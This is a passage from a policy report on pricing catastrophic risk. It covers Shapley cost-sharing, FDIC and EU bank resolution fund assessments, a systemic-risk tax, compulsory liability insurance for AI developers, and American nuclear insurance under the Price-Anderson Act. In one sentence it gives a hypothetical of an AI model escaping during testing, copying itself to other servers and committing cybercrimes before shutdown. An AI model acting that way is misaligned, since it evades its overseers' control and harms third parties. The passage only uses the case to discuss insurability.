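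Shapley shares also give the better incentive in this example. Suppose each factory could treat its waste for $5 million a year. Treating the waste from all five would cost $25 million and remove $100 million of expected harm. Under marginal charges, a factory whose neighbours are all polluting pays nothing, so it has no charge to save by treating its waste, and the pollution can continue indefinitely. Under Shapley charges, each factory avoids a charge of at least $20 million by spending $5 million, whatever the others do. Marginal charges correctly price one firm's decision when the others' decisions are fixed, but they can fail when the solution requires several firms to change at once.

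Shapley shares also have a weakness, because they depend on how one counts the parties. If two of the factories merged and kept polluting, the merged firm would be one of four contributors and owe $25 million, whereas the two had owed $40 million between them.

### Four simpler rules

Few authorities could estimate the risk from every possible group of firms, so actual schemes use simpler rules. For example, an industry with $100 million of expected harm might have two firms, Old and New. Old runs a small, outdated plant that accounts for 20% of the industry's output, 80% of its risk and 10% of its assets. New accounts for the rest.

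| Rule | Old pays | New pays | How a firm can lower its bill | How a firm might game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $50 million | $50 million | Only by leaving | Merge with another member |
| Volume | $20 million | $80 million | Produce less | Switch to an activity the charge does not count |
| Assessed risk | $80 million | $20 million | Reduce its measured risk | Improve the indicators without improving safety |
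| Ability to pay | $10 million | $90 million | Own less | Move assets to an affiliate |

Equal shares are cheap to administer and hard to dispute, and they are fair if the members are similar. American nuclear operators accept equal shares for the contributions they make after an accident. Charging by volume, as the oil spill funds do with barrels, is reasonable when each unit carries about the same risk. In this industry, a unit of Old's output is 16 times as dangerous as a unit of New's, so a charge on volume would make New, the safer firm, pay most of the bill.

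Charging by assessed risk comes closest to McCarthy's view that people owe compensation for the risks they impose, and it is the only one of the four rules that lowers the charge for a firm that becomes safer without shrinking. But a bad risk score can be less fair than a count of barrels and easier to manipulate. According to Garnett and colleagues, when the FDIC chose the financial ratios for its 2007 system, it left out the reserves that banks hold against bad loans, because a bank could have lowered its premium by setting aside too little.

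Charging by ability to pay is the method most likely to raise the money, though it has little to do with who created the risk. If Old has only $50 million, it cannot pay an $80 million charge. In most industries it might be right to let such a charge close Old down, since a plant that cannot cover its expected harm is probably not worth running. Banking is an exception, because a bank's failure is the event the premium insures against.

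### Deposit insurance in the United States

An American bank's assessment, or premium, is its assessment rate multiplied by its assessment base. The base is its average total assets minus its average tangible equity, which is roughly what it owes. The FDIC's *Historical Information on Assessment Rates* (2024) lists initial rates of 5 to 32 basis points (hundredths of a percent) a year for established banks from January 2023. Adjustments for how a bank funds itself widen the range for large banks to between 2.5 and 42 basis points. A bank with $100 billion in assets and $10 billion in tangible equity would pay $45 million a year at 5 basis points and $288 million at 32.

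The rate for a small bank, generally one with less than $10 billion in assets, depends on financial ratios and on its CAMELS rating, the supervisors' rating of its condition from 1 (best) to 5. The FDIC gives each large bank one score for its ability to withstand stress and another for how much the fund would lose if it failed. These scores correspond roughly to p and H.

For almost 60 years all banks paid the same rate. When the FDIC introduced risk-based rates in 1993, it set them between 23 and 31 basis points, so the riskiest group paid about a third more than the safest. Garnett and colleagues report that 0.77% of banks in the safest group failed within five years, compared with 28.84% in the riskiest, a 37-fold difference. The data cover 1985 to 2000, with the categories applied retrospectively to the early years. The FDIC knew that its charges did not reflect the full difference in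 risk, but it wanted to avoid harming weak banks and needed a lot of revenue from the healthy majority to rebuild its fund.

The spread widened in 2007, when the agency replaced its nine groups with four categories.

| Risk category | Annual rate in 2007–2008 (basis points) | Banks that failed within five years (2007–2012 data) |
|---|---|---|
| I | 5 to 7 | 0.51% in the safest quarter, 4.57% in the riskiest |
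| II | 10 | 4.82% |
| III | 28 | 13.09% |
| IV | 43 | 60.60% |

Category IV banks paid about nine times as much as the safest banks and failed about 120 times as often. Expected losses also depend on how much each failure costs the fund, but the FDIC said that its rates for the three riskier categories were well below the historical cost of failures. Safer banks made up the difference. Broad categories can also group together banks with very different risks. The riskiest quarter of Category I failed almost as often as Category II.

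The 2016 pricing method for small banks looks much better than the old one at ranking them by risk of failure. For predictions as of the end of 2006, Garnett and colleagues report accuracy ratios of 0.35 for the old method and 0.70 for the new one, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. However, the FDIC had fitted the new model to data that included the crisis, so this test shows how well the model explains those failures, not how well it would have predicted them in 2006.

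In 1996 Congress barred the FDIC from charging healthy banks for deposit insurance while its fund held at least 1.25% of insured deposits, and about 95% of institutions paid nothing until the end of 2006. More than 1,100 new banks received insurance on $262 billion of deposits without ever having paid a premium. Although the fund had enough money, most banks still imposed some risk on it, and they could take more risk at no extra charge as long as they stayed in the top category.

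The size of the fund continues to affect the price. In 2022 Mitchell's *Final Rule on Assessments, Revised Deposit Insurance Assessment Rates* recommended adding 2 basis points to every bank's initial rate to help rebuild the fund. In June 2026, with the fund restored, the FDIC proposed cutting rates by 2 basis points for small banks and 1 for large ones (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). The Kansas City Fed estimated that the annual bill for established community banks would fall to $1.1 billion. Neither change depends on whether a particular bank has become more or less risky. The proposal also includes a discount of up to 1 basis point for large banks that prepare the information a buyer would need if they failed. This discount does tie the charge to risk, because it rewards a bank for reducing the harm its failure would do.

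After Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in 2023, the government protected their uninsured depositors, and the FDIC had to recover the cost through a special assessment. It charged banks 3.36 basis points a quarter on the uninsured deposits above $5 billion that they held on 31 December 2022. In the FDIC's example, a bank with $2.5 billion above the threshold would owe $840,000 a quarter. Because the charge was based on past deposits, banks could not avoid it by moving deposits after the failures, but they also could not reduce it by becoming safer. When the original rate looked likely to collect too much, the FDIC cut it to 2.97 basis points for the eighth quarter.

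### The Single Resolution Fund

The European Union's Single Resolution Fund, which helps to pay for dealing with failing banks in 21 countries, starts from the other end. The authority decides how much to raise in a year and then divides that amount among the banks. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2015/63* (2014) sets the method:

contribution of bank i = T × (Bᵢ × Rᵢ) / Σ(Bⱼ × Rⱼ)

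T is the year's target. B is a bank's liabilities minus its own funds (roughly, its capital) and the deposits that a guarantee scheme covers. R is a risk multiplier between 0.8 and 1.5, and the sum runs over all contributing banks. As adopted in 2014, the rules gave 50% of the weight in R to a bank's risk exposure, 20% to the stability of its funding, 10% to its importance to the financial system and 20% to other indicators such as its trading activity and complexity. The smallest banks pay lump sums instead.

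This formula balances the budget exactly, like Shapley shares, but needs no estimate of expected harm. Size matters much more than risk, since the riskiest bank pays less than twice as much as the safest bank with the same base. Because the formula divides a fixed total, the other banks pay more if one becomes safer, and no bank's bill would change if every multiplier fell by the same proportion.

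Banks paid €11.3 billion in 2023, the last year of the fund's build-up, according to the Single Resolution Board's *2023 marks end of ‘build-up’ phase of SRF* (2023). The target was 1% of covered deposits. The fund held over €81 billion at the end of 2025, so the Board announced that banks would not need to contribute in 2026, for the third year in a row. The risk formula therefore has no effect at present on what a bank pays, as was the case in the United States from 1996 to 2006. The Commission has nevertheless continued to revise the formula, and in February 2026 it adopted amendments to the regulation that delete one of the risk indicators and change the calculation for certain institutions.

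A fund with a target size can keep giving members an incentive to reduce risk only if it continues to charge them after reaching that target. It then has to decide what to do with the surplus, which it could, for example, return as equal dividends while still charging riskier members more.

### A tax on failing together

Neither formula fully accounts for interaction between banks. A bank that fails alone can sell its loans to healthier rivals, and its borrowers can go elsewhere, but when many banks are short of capital at once, nobody can buy the loans or lend to the borrowers. *How Do Government Guarantees Affect Deposit Supply* notes that FDIC premiums typically reflect average losses and leave out the extra compensation investors would demand for losses that come in bad times.

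Viral Acharya, Lasse Pedersen, Thomas Philippon and Matthew Richardson proposed a tax to fill this gap in *Measuring Systemic Risk* (2017). They define a systemic crisis as a state in which the banking sector's total capital falls below a set fraction of its total assets. In simplified form, a bank's tax is the sum of two amounts:

(probability that the bank fails) × (expected loss on its government-guaranteed debt if it does)

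(probability of a systemic crisis) × (cost to the economy per dollar of missing capital) × (the bank's expected capital shortfall in a crisis)

The first amount resembles an ordinary deposit insurance premium. The second can differ between two banks that are equally likely to fail and would have equal losses if they did. Suppose one lends to local farmers and tends to fail when harvests are bad, while the other holds the same mortgage securities as everyone else and would on average be $20 billion short of capital in a crisis. If the chance of a crisis is 2% a year and each missing dollar of capital costs the economy one dollar, the bank with the mortgage securities owes an extra $400 million a year. The farm lender owes nothing extra if it would have exactly the required capital in a crisis.

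The crisis part of the tax also adds up across banks, unlike the marginal charges on the racing firms. In this model, the damage depends on the sector's total shortfall, which is the sum of the banks' individual shortfalls, with any bank's spare capital counted as a negative. Each missing dollar does the same damage whichever bank it is missing from. Two firms in a technology race have no comparable unit that an authority could count and add.

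Because crises are rare, the shortfall must be estimated from milder events. The paper measures a bank's average share price fall on the stock market's worst 5% of days, and combines this with the bank's leverage (how much it relies on borrowed money). Figures from before the crisis helped predict which American financial firms lost the most market value between July 2007 and the end of 2008. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one crisis, and the next might come from something that does not show up on ordinary bad days. The tax remains a proposal, although Kim and Rezende (2019) observe in *Deposit Insurance Premiums and Arbitrage* that recent theories of deposit insurance pricing also take account of large banks failing together.

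### Whether the rates changed behaviour

The best evidence comes from the mid-1990s, when American law happened to make institutions with the same risk classification pay different prices for the same deposit insurance. The FDIC ran two funds, one mainly for banks and the other mainly for savings institutions. The bank fund reached its required size first, so its members' premiums fell in the third quarter of 1995, while members of the savings fund paid the old rates until the end of 1996. The bank fund also came to charge more for added risk. A well-capitalised institution that fell from the best supervisory group to the worst paid 17 basis points more in the bank fund, but only 6 more in the savings fund.

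Shoukry (2024), in *Insurance Pricing, Distortions, and Moral Hazard*, compared the two groups before, during and after this period. Risky institutions were more likely to move to a better premium category if they belonged to the bank fund, where improvement saved them more. Safe institutions in that fund were less likely to move to a worse one. These differences appeared during the six quarters or just before, when institutions could see the change coming, and mostly disappeared when the two schedules matched.

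The study defines safety by the same capital ratios and ratings that set the premium, so some institutions may have improved their classification more than their safety. But banks in worse categories failed much more often, and extra capital absorbs losses, so risk-based rates probably made some banks safer, even though the differences in price were fairly small.

Higher premiums also had less welcome effects. Shoukry found that savings fund members cut their deposits by about 1.2 percentage points as a share of liabilities and borrowed instead from the Federal Home Loan Banks, because the FDIC did not charge premiums on those loans. They also held less cash and lent more, apparently to earn back what the premiums cost them. Some institutions with deposits in both funds found a way to move them into the cheaper one. Even after these adjustments, the higher premiums reduced annual profits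 by about 0.165% of assets, roughly a fifth of what savings fund members had been earning. Raising every rate by the same amount can therefore push firms towards risk, without the incentive towards safety that comes from charging riskier firms much more.

Congress closed the funding loophole in 2010 by ordering the FDIC to charge for nearly all liabilities instead of domestic deposits alone. Banks with more than $10 billion in assets held 80% of the industry's assets but had been paying 70% of the premiums. Their share of the premiums rose to about 80%. Garnett and colleagues cite a Bank for International Settlements study which found that American banks then relied more on deposits and less on volatile wholesale funding. The study found no such shift at American branches of foreign banks, which the change did not affect.

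The broader base also discouraged some small banks from holding reserves at the Federal Reserve, one of the safest assets available to them. A bank that borrows money and leaves it there now pays a premium on it, although the Federal Reserve will certainly pay it back. Kim and Rezende studied small banks whose rates were near the minimum of 5 basis points, where the formula stops reducing the premium for lower risk. They estimated that one extra basis point cut an average bank's excess reserves from $6 million to $1 million and raised its lending to other banks from $4 million to $17 million.

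## Compulsory insurance and its effect on safety

The FDIC calculates each bank's premium from a published formula. When a government makes liability insurance compulsory, private insurers calculate the premiums instead, and each firm must find an insurer willing to cover it. The effect on the industry's safety depends largely on how closely insurers monitor firms and how closely premiums match each firm's risk.

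### From an uncertain loss to a yearly bill

As Shavell showed, judgment-proof firms seldom buy enough insurance voluntarily, so the law has to require it. When a firm applies, the insurer's underwriter, who decides which risks to accept, examines the firm and may refuse to cover it. If the insurer accepts, it sets a premium to cover the claims it expects to pay, its expenses and the cost of holding capital for a bad year. The policy sets a limit on what the insurer will pay and often a deductible, the first part of any loss, which the firm pays itself. Inspectors may visit during the year, and the insurer can make repairs a condition of further cover. After an accident, the insurer investigates the claims and pays the valid ones up to the limit.

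Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, describes premiums as bringing expected losses forward and spreading them over time. A judgment-proof firm that must buy insurance pays for its risk every year and can pay less by becoming safer, even though it has no more assets to lose in an accident than before.

This can matter a lot for the firm from the first example, which has $10 billion in assets and a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm. The firm could cut that chance to 0.5% by spending $200 million. The table leaves out the insurer's expenses and profit.

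| Arrangement | Firm's expected cost without the precaution | With the precaution (excluding the $200 million) | Reward for taking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $100 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| Full cover, with a premium that follows the risk | $1 billion | $500 million | $500 million |
| Full cover, with the same premium either way | $1 billion | $1 billion | Nothing |
| $20 billion of cover, with a premium that follows the risk | $300 million | $150 million | $150 million |

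The precaution pays for itself only under full cover with a premium that depends on the firm's risk. If every firm pays the same premium, compulsory insurance removes even the weak incentive that the uninsured firm had. The limit in the last row is too low, because the firm would need $30 billion of cover, on top of its own $10 billion, before the precaution was worth its price.

Insurance can improve safety even if the insurer measures risk imperfectly. Let r be the share of any fall in expected claims that the insurer passes on through a lower premium. With full cover and no deductible, insurance changes the reward for a little more care from −p′(x)·A to −r·p′(x)·H, so it strengthens the incentive only if r is greater than A/H. In the example, r must exceed 10%, and at 40% the firm would take the precaution. A firm that could pay for all the harm itself would need an r above 100%, so even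 a perfectly accurate premium could not improve on ordinary liability. Trout likewise concludes that insurers can bring firms closer to the right level of care only where something has already distorted their incentives.

Some evidence supports the theory for smaller harms. Trout cites Judson Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), which studied oil and gas producers in Texas after the state introduced an insurance requirement. The requirement made it harder for producers to escape environmental costs through bankruptcy. Small producers cut back or left the industry, and environmental outcomes improved. But leaking and abandoned wells are common enough for an insurer to learn which operators are dangerous, and that is much harder to learn for a kind of accident that has never happened.

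Instead of requiring insurance, a government could require firms to hold more assets of their own. According to Trout, economic theories conflict on which is better. An asset requirement may work better when a firm mainly controls how likely an accident is, and insurance may work better when the firm mainly controls how bad the accident would be.

Neither requirement helps when the law would not make the firm pay. A liability insurer pays only what its policyholder owes, so its premium depends on both the chance of an accident and the chance that victims will sue and win. Compulsory insurance therefore removes the limit that a firm's assets place on its incentives, but it does not change the probability of being sued, Shavell's q. If a catastrophe left no one to claim, the insurer would pay nothing and have no reason to charge for the risk. Firms also cannot buy cover for harm they do on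 purpose, which is why Trout says that insurers will never replace the police.

### Moral hazard, adverse selection and the winner's curse

The third row of the table covers moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. It is usually worse in liability insurance than in insurance on one's own property or health. A homeowner with generous fire cover still has a reason to prevent fires, because a fire could injure them, but a factory owner may lose little from an accident that harms the neighbours if an insurer pays their compensation.

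Insurers can reduce moral hazard, the tendency of insured firms to take less care, in several ways, which they need more as a policy's limit rises. They can leave the firm to pay part of each loss, base its premium on its own risk, monitor it, require safety practices or refuse to insure it. They can also reject a claim if the firm has broken the terms of its policy, but this leaves victims unpaid, and compensating them is one purpose of compulsory insurance. A government could instead make the insurer pay victims first and then recover the money from the firm, although a firm without the assets to cover the damage could not repay much of it.

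Adverse selection occurs when riskier customers are more eager to buy insurance and the insurer cannot tell them apart from safer ones. Suppose one firm's expected harm is $500 million and another's is $1.5 billion. An insurer that charges both the average of $1 billion undercharges the dangerous firm and overcharges the safe one. If the safe firm leaves, the premium has to rise to $1.5 billion. Compulsory insurance prevents the safe firm from leaving, and Trout expects it to eliminate the problem. However, the safe firm still pays twice its expected harm until the insurer learns which firm is which.

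The winner's curse affects even firms that estimate a risk honestly. Suppose three developers are each considering a project worth $700 million, with a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm. The first puts the chance at 0.2%, the second at 1% and the third at 1.8%. Their average is right, but the first developer thinks the expected harm is only $200 million, so it goes ahead while the others stop. The firms that most underestimate a risk invest most in the risky activity, even if every firm intends to count the harm as its own loss. Trout sees this danger in AI, a young industry with many venture-backed companies and confident founders.

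An insurer can correct the mistake by quoting all three developers $1 billion. But if three insurers made the same three estimates, the most optimistic would quote $200 million and win all the business. With a true risk of 1% a year, it would have about an 82% chance of going 20 years without a claim from a given developer, and during that time it would appear to be the best-run insurer in the market.

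Trout discusses other distortions that a premium might correct. People often underinsure against rare disasters, and a manager who gives little thought to a 1% chance of ruin will notice an annual bill. He also reviews work by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric on firms in financial trouble. They point out that the owners of a bankrupt firm lose its future profits as well as its present assets. This can make a firm very careful if accidents are the main threat to its survival, but if the main threat is poor sales, it may spend even less on safety than the judgment-proof model predicts. They doubt that insurance would help much and prefer asset requirements. Trout replies that a higher asset requirement would put more firms close to closure. He is unsure what premiums would do, since they are a heavy regular cost but also protect the firm from a sudden one.

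### The dispute over insurers as regulators

In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued that insurance can reduce moral hazard. They compared insurers to regulators, because insurers assess risks, decide which safety measures are worthwhile and monitor conduct. They also compared them to courts, because insurers verify harm and work out who caused it. Supporters of this view point to insurers that audited their customers, enforced private safety codes, paid for safety research and lobbied for stricter laws. American car insurers, for example, fund an institute that rates how well vehicles protect people in a crash.

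Insurers can gain from precautions that no single customer would pay for. A blog post from LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, gives the example of a fire-resistant house, which also protects the houses next to it, though its owner gets no payment for that benefit. An insurer that covers most of the street saves money on the neighboring houses too, so it has more reason to pay for the improvement.

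Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz disagreed in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). Trout draws on their work for cases in which insurers failed to control moral hazard or cooperate with one another, or charged too little in order to win customers. Some insurers encouraged box-checking or helped firms hide information that could have been used against them in court. These practices can reduce what an insurer pays without reducing the number of people hurt.

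Both sides accept that insurers sometimes make an activity safer, but they disagree about how often. The answer depends mainly on whether improving safety is the insurer's most profitable choice. An insurer that spends $10 million discovering a safer method bears the whole cost, but rivals with similar customers also benefit. It can often protect itself more cheaply by raising premiums, lowering coverage limits or excluding the risk from its policies. The LawAI example assumes that one company insures most of the street, and the argument would be much weaker if 20 insurers shared it.

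Trout's framework, from December 2025, is meant to predict which side will be right in a particular industry. The first step is to assess how badly incentives are distorted without insurance, which determines how much good insurers could do. The second is to assess whether they are likely to do it, given the type of policyholder, risk, insurer and market. Insurance improves safety overall if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard its policy creates.

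He finds less scope for insurers to improve safety when the victims are a firm's own customers, because customers can stop buying a product they notice is dangerous, while other victims can't put that pressure on the firm. He finds the most scope in rare accidents that cause more than $100 million of harm to third parties, such as a nuclear meltdown or a major oil spill. His AI example is a model that escapes during testing, copies itself to other servers and commits several serious cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down.

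Premiums alone would not correct every distortion in such an industry. If AI developers race because the first to market gains a lasting advantage, a premium equal to the expected loss leaves them with the same trade-off between speed and safety as full liability would. Trout expects more from what insurers do directly, such as developing safety codes and paying for research. An insurer that covers all the competitors doesn't mind which of them wins, so it has no reason to relax its standards for speed. He thinks this could establish a minimum level of safety, though not necessarily the best level.

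He recommends a narrow mandate for AI that covers catastrophic risks, with high limits and a single specialist insurer, ideally a mutual owned by the developers. A single insurer would not have to match a rival's recklessly low quote, and it would keep the benefit of its own research. But this gives up much of the competition that made private insurers seem attractive as regulators. If the insurer overcharged or inspected badly, developers could not switch to another, so a great deal would depend on who owned and supervised it.

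Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance company that could gain business from a mandate. He states that the company did not fund the research, which had support from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative. His framework also includes conditions under which insurance makes matters worse. It does not quantify the effects of insurance, so it can identify promising industries but cannot show that a mandate for AI would improve safety on balance.

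### The American nuclear pool

Nuclear insurance is the closest thing to a working example of what Trout proposes. American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) is a pool of insurance companies that jointly cover nuclear operators' liability. Its main policy pays for injuries, property damage and some environmental clean-up costs that nuclear material causes at a plant or during transport. Operators buy it to comply with the Price-Anderson Act, the 1957 law on nuclear liability. The policy pays at most $500 million per site over its lifetime, and operators share costs above that amount through a separate, industry-wide layer of coverage.

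ANI sets each site's premium based on features such as the reactor's type, size and location, and on an engineering rating of the plant's performance. Its engineers inspect the plants and recommend improvements. In principle, a reactor operator can lower its premium without producing less electricity, which was impossible under the government's old indemnity fees. Location and reactor type don't change after construction, so only the rating can lower the premium for better operation from one year to the next.

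Insurers' inspections could affect safety more than the premium does. An operator that must have insurance cannot ignore the only pool that sells it, because a refusal to renew could close the plant even if the policy is small. But the pool's financial motive for inspecting is limited by what it could lose. With a $500 million policy, the insurers would cover only 1% of the damage from a $50 billion accident. They would lose the same amount in a $1 billion accident, so they would have no greater financial interest in preventing the larger one.

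ANI also refunds premiums. Under the industry credit rating plan, the insurers put part of each premium into a reserve for claims and return what is left about ten years later, according to the losses of all the insured sites. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021) reports the plan's payments up to 2018. This is a practical way to price a risk that nobody can estimate well, because the insurers can charge a cautious amount at first and return some of it to the operators if the accidents they feared do not happen.

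The refunds give each operator only a weak reason to take care. Suppose 50 operators, each with one site, have equal shares in the reserve, and a leak at one site leads to a $5 million claim. Each operator's refund falls by $100,000, so the one that could have prevented the leak bears only a fiftieth of the cost through its refund. The other 49 operators bear the rest, which gives them some reason to care about one another's standards.

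It is hard to establish how well nuclear insurers judged the risk. Trout cites a 1981 study of their accuracy, but researchers then had very little experience to check estimates against, because the United States had seen only one major accident at a commercial nuclear power plant, at Three Mile Island in 1979. One accident in 500 years of reactor operation, for example, is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 90 to 1 in 20,000 a year. An insurer's estimate and a government agency's could differ by a factor of 100 and both fall within that range.

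The nuclear record shows that insurers will cover a frightening technology for decades if the law requires operators to buy insurance and limits what each policy must pay. It is weaker evidence that insurers made reactors safer, because federal regulators inspected the same plants throughout and operators had their own reasons to avoid destroying an expensive reactor.

### Cover for AI companies in late 2026

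No law requires American AI developers to insure against catastrophes, and many insurers have been trying to reduce their exposure to AI. On 23 November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley had asked regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude liabilities from AI tools such as chatbots and agents. PYMNTS's *Insurers Uneasy About Covering Corporate AI Risks* reports that Berkley's proposed exclusion would apply to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Asking for permission does not commit an insurer to using an exclusion, but state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of such requests by April 2026, according to a report in The Information cited in CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026).

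CSIS calls excluding AI from insurance cover "regulating by withdrawal". An exclusion puts a price on using AI, since a business without cover must bear any loss itself. But it applies equally to careful and careless users, and neither learns from it how to be safer. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, urges insurers to reward good practice instead.

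Ordinary American liability policies have long excluded nuclear accidents too, and ANI designed its main policy to fit closely with that exclusion. Nuclear operators could therefore buy specialist cover, and the law required them to. Insurers have introduced exclusions for AI, but so far there is no equivalent duty to buy cover. A few specialists have entered the market. S&P Global reported in February 2026 that the startup Testudo sells cover for generative AI.

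Insurers have reason to be cautious because, as EconoFact notes, they lack reliable data for predicting large AI losses. Semafor draws a comparison with cyber insurance in the 2010s, when insurers without a record of past attacks suffered heavy losses. They responded by raising premiums, narrowing their cover and building better risk models. Only the risk models could help them tell a well-protected company from a vulnerable one. AI developers may also be harder to inspect than a nuclear plant. Ed Pocock, writing for the broker Gallagher, observes that Anthropic restricted access to its model Mythos because of what it could do in cyberattacks, and that this kept out people whom reinsurers (companies that insure insurers) rely on to evaluate such systems. A mandate could require developers to give underwriters access, but each additional person with access would make such a model harder to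 secure.

The small number of leading developers also makes them difficult to insure. If five of them each paid $1 billion a year for $100 billion of cover, the insurer would collect $5 billion a year and need 20 years of premiums to pay one full claim. A car insurer has millions of customers and can rely on them not all crashing in the same week. An insurer of five AI companies would need enormous capital from the first day, and a flaw common to several models could lead to several claims at once.

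The cover that developers hold is far smaller. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks with the help of Aon, an insurance broker. Insurance Journal (2025) adds that another person familiar with the policy said the amount was significantly lower. All the sources agreed that the cover fell far short of the potential losses from the lawsuits OpenAI was facing, which concern matters such as copyright rather than catastrophes.

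OpenAI and Anthropic both considered using investors' money to settle claims. OpenAI had also discussed setting up a captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures, according to *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*, a *Financial Times* report by Criddle and Harris (2025). OpenAI said it had insurance but no captive at that time. A captive can help a company set money aside for later claims. But if the captive has no outside capital, the parent still bears the loss and no independent underwriter checks its estimate of the risk. Trout would therefore not let developers satisfy an insurance mandate with a pure captive.

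Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion over its alleged use of pirated books, five times the highest figure reported for OpenAI's insurance cover. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance did not pay the full amount and that the company has given uncapped indemnities, or promises to reimburse others without a maximum.

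Anthropic filed its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October, before selling shares to the public. In it, the company told investors that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed the capacity of any single insurer, and possibly of the whole insurance industry (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). It also said that its existing policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (quoted in Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that the company also doubted insurers' expertise.

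Companies list remote dangers in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so this statement does not measure how much insurers could pay. But it is consistent with the nuclear market, where the limit is still $500 million per site more than 60 years after the Price-Anderson Act.

With limits this low, the premiums under a mandate would give developers little extra incentive to take precautions. For the firm with $10 billion in assets, a compulsory policy of $300 million would increase the reward for the $200 million precaution from $50 million to $51.5 million. A mandate could still improve safety if insurers inspected developers well and were prepared to refuse to cover them, but insurers would have very little of their own money at risk.

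## Retrospective premiums among nuclear operators

ANI's policy is the first layer of cover for an American nuclear accident. If claims exceed its $500 million limit, the owners of every large reactor in the country must contribute to the rest, wherever the accident happened and whoever caused it. Owners commit to these retrospective premiums in advance but pay them only after such an accident. The premiums bring the total cover to about $16 billion.

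### How operators replaced the government

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to make money available for victims and to stop the fear of enormous claims from keeping private companies out of nuclear power. Arceneaux and colleagues describe the original arrangement in a 2021 review for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. Operators bought $60 million of liability insurance, the most they could get, and the government promised to pay the next $500 million. The Act capped total liability at $560 million, or about $5 billion in 2019 dollars.

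Over the next 25 years Congress shifted responsibility for covering accidents from the government to the operators. From 1965, each extra dollar of private insurance reduced the government's promise by a dollar. In 1975 Congress added a second layer, which required owners to pay up to $5 million per large reactor after an accident that exhausted the private insurance. When the NRC licensed the 80th large reactor in November 1982, the owners' commitments reached $400 million. Together with $160 million of private insurance, they met the $560 million limit on liability, so the government no longer had to cover large reactors. The limit has since risen with the cover. Congress raised the maximum contribution to $63 million per reactor in 1988 and $95.8 million in 2005, and the NRC must adjust it for inflation at least every five years.

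Private insurers contributed little to this growth. The $60 million they offered in 1957 was worth $546 million in 2019 dollars, more than the $450 million they offered in 2019.

In 2021 the NRC's reviewers recommended extending the Act for ten years. Congress extended it by 40 years in 2024, to the end of 2065, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). The expiry date affects new reactors, because existing ones keep their cover for as long as they operate.

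### Whom victims sue and what they must prove

Under the main international treaties, liability channelling places all legal liability for a nuclear accident on the operator. American law channels only the cost. A victim may still sue the company that supplied a faulty valve, but the operator's insurance and the industry's contributions pay on the supplier's behalf. Victims can therefore claim against the operator without working out which of dozens of contractors was responsible. But because a supplier pays nothing towards the damage its valve causes, the operator, as its customer, has to insist on good valves.

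A 1966 amendment removed most of the usual defences after a severe accident. If the NRC finds that a release of radiation has caused substantial damage beyond the plant, defendants can no longer argue that they took reasonable care or that the victim was at fault. The claimant has to prove only that the radioactive material caused the injury or damage, and how much it cost. Defendants also cannot object that a claim is too late if the victim sues within three years of discovering the injury and its cause. Congress originally limited this protection to the ten years after the accident and extended it to 20 years in 1975. It removed the limit in 1988, which could matter a great deal to someone whose cancer appears 30 years after an accident.

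A person who develops cancer after a nuclear accident would still find it hard to prove that the accident caused it. A presidential commission studied the problem in 1990 and considered paying everyone exposed a small sum for the added risk, much as McCarthy's Direct Payment Rule would. It rejected this as a complete solution because people who never fell ill would receive a windfall and those who did would get far too little. It also rejected paying everyone who was exposed and later developed cancer, because so many people develop cancer anyway that the industry would have been paying for illnesses it had not caused. But the commission thought that existing law would turn away many deserving claimants. Congress held hearings on the report and took no further action, so state law still decides how much proof a victim needs.

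### A $6 billion accident and a $90 billion accident

In February 2025 the second layer covered 95 reactors. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* explains that these were the 94 in operation and San Onofre 1, which still participates. For one accident, each owner can owe up to $158.0 million per reactor, plus a surcharge of up to 5% if that is not enough, for a maximum of $165.9 million. No owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in a year. The total for one accident is $500 million plus 95 × $165.9 million, or about $16.3 billion. The eCFR's *Provisions Applicable Only to Applicants and Licensees Other Than Federal Agencies* shows that these limits had not changed by mid-August 2026. The next inflation adjustment is due by 2028.

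If L is the loss and it exceeds $500 million, the contribution is

amount owed per reactor = (L − $500 million) / 95, up to $165.9 million

Suppose an accident causes $6 billion of damage. The first layer pays $0.5 billion, and the remaining $5.5 billion comes to $57.9 million per reactor. Because of the annual limit, owners would pay $24.7 million per reactor in each of the first two years and $8.5 million in the third. Victims would receive full compensation, but some would wait until the third year for it.

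| Loss | Owed per reactor | Time to collect | Share of the loss covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 million | Nothing | None | 100% |
| $6 billion | $57.9 million | 3 years | 100% |
| $30 billion | $165.9 million | About 7 years | 54% |
| $90 billion | $165.9 million | About 7 years | 18% |

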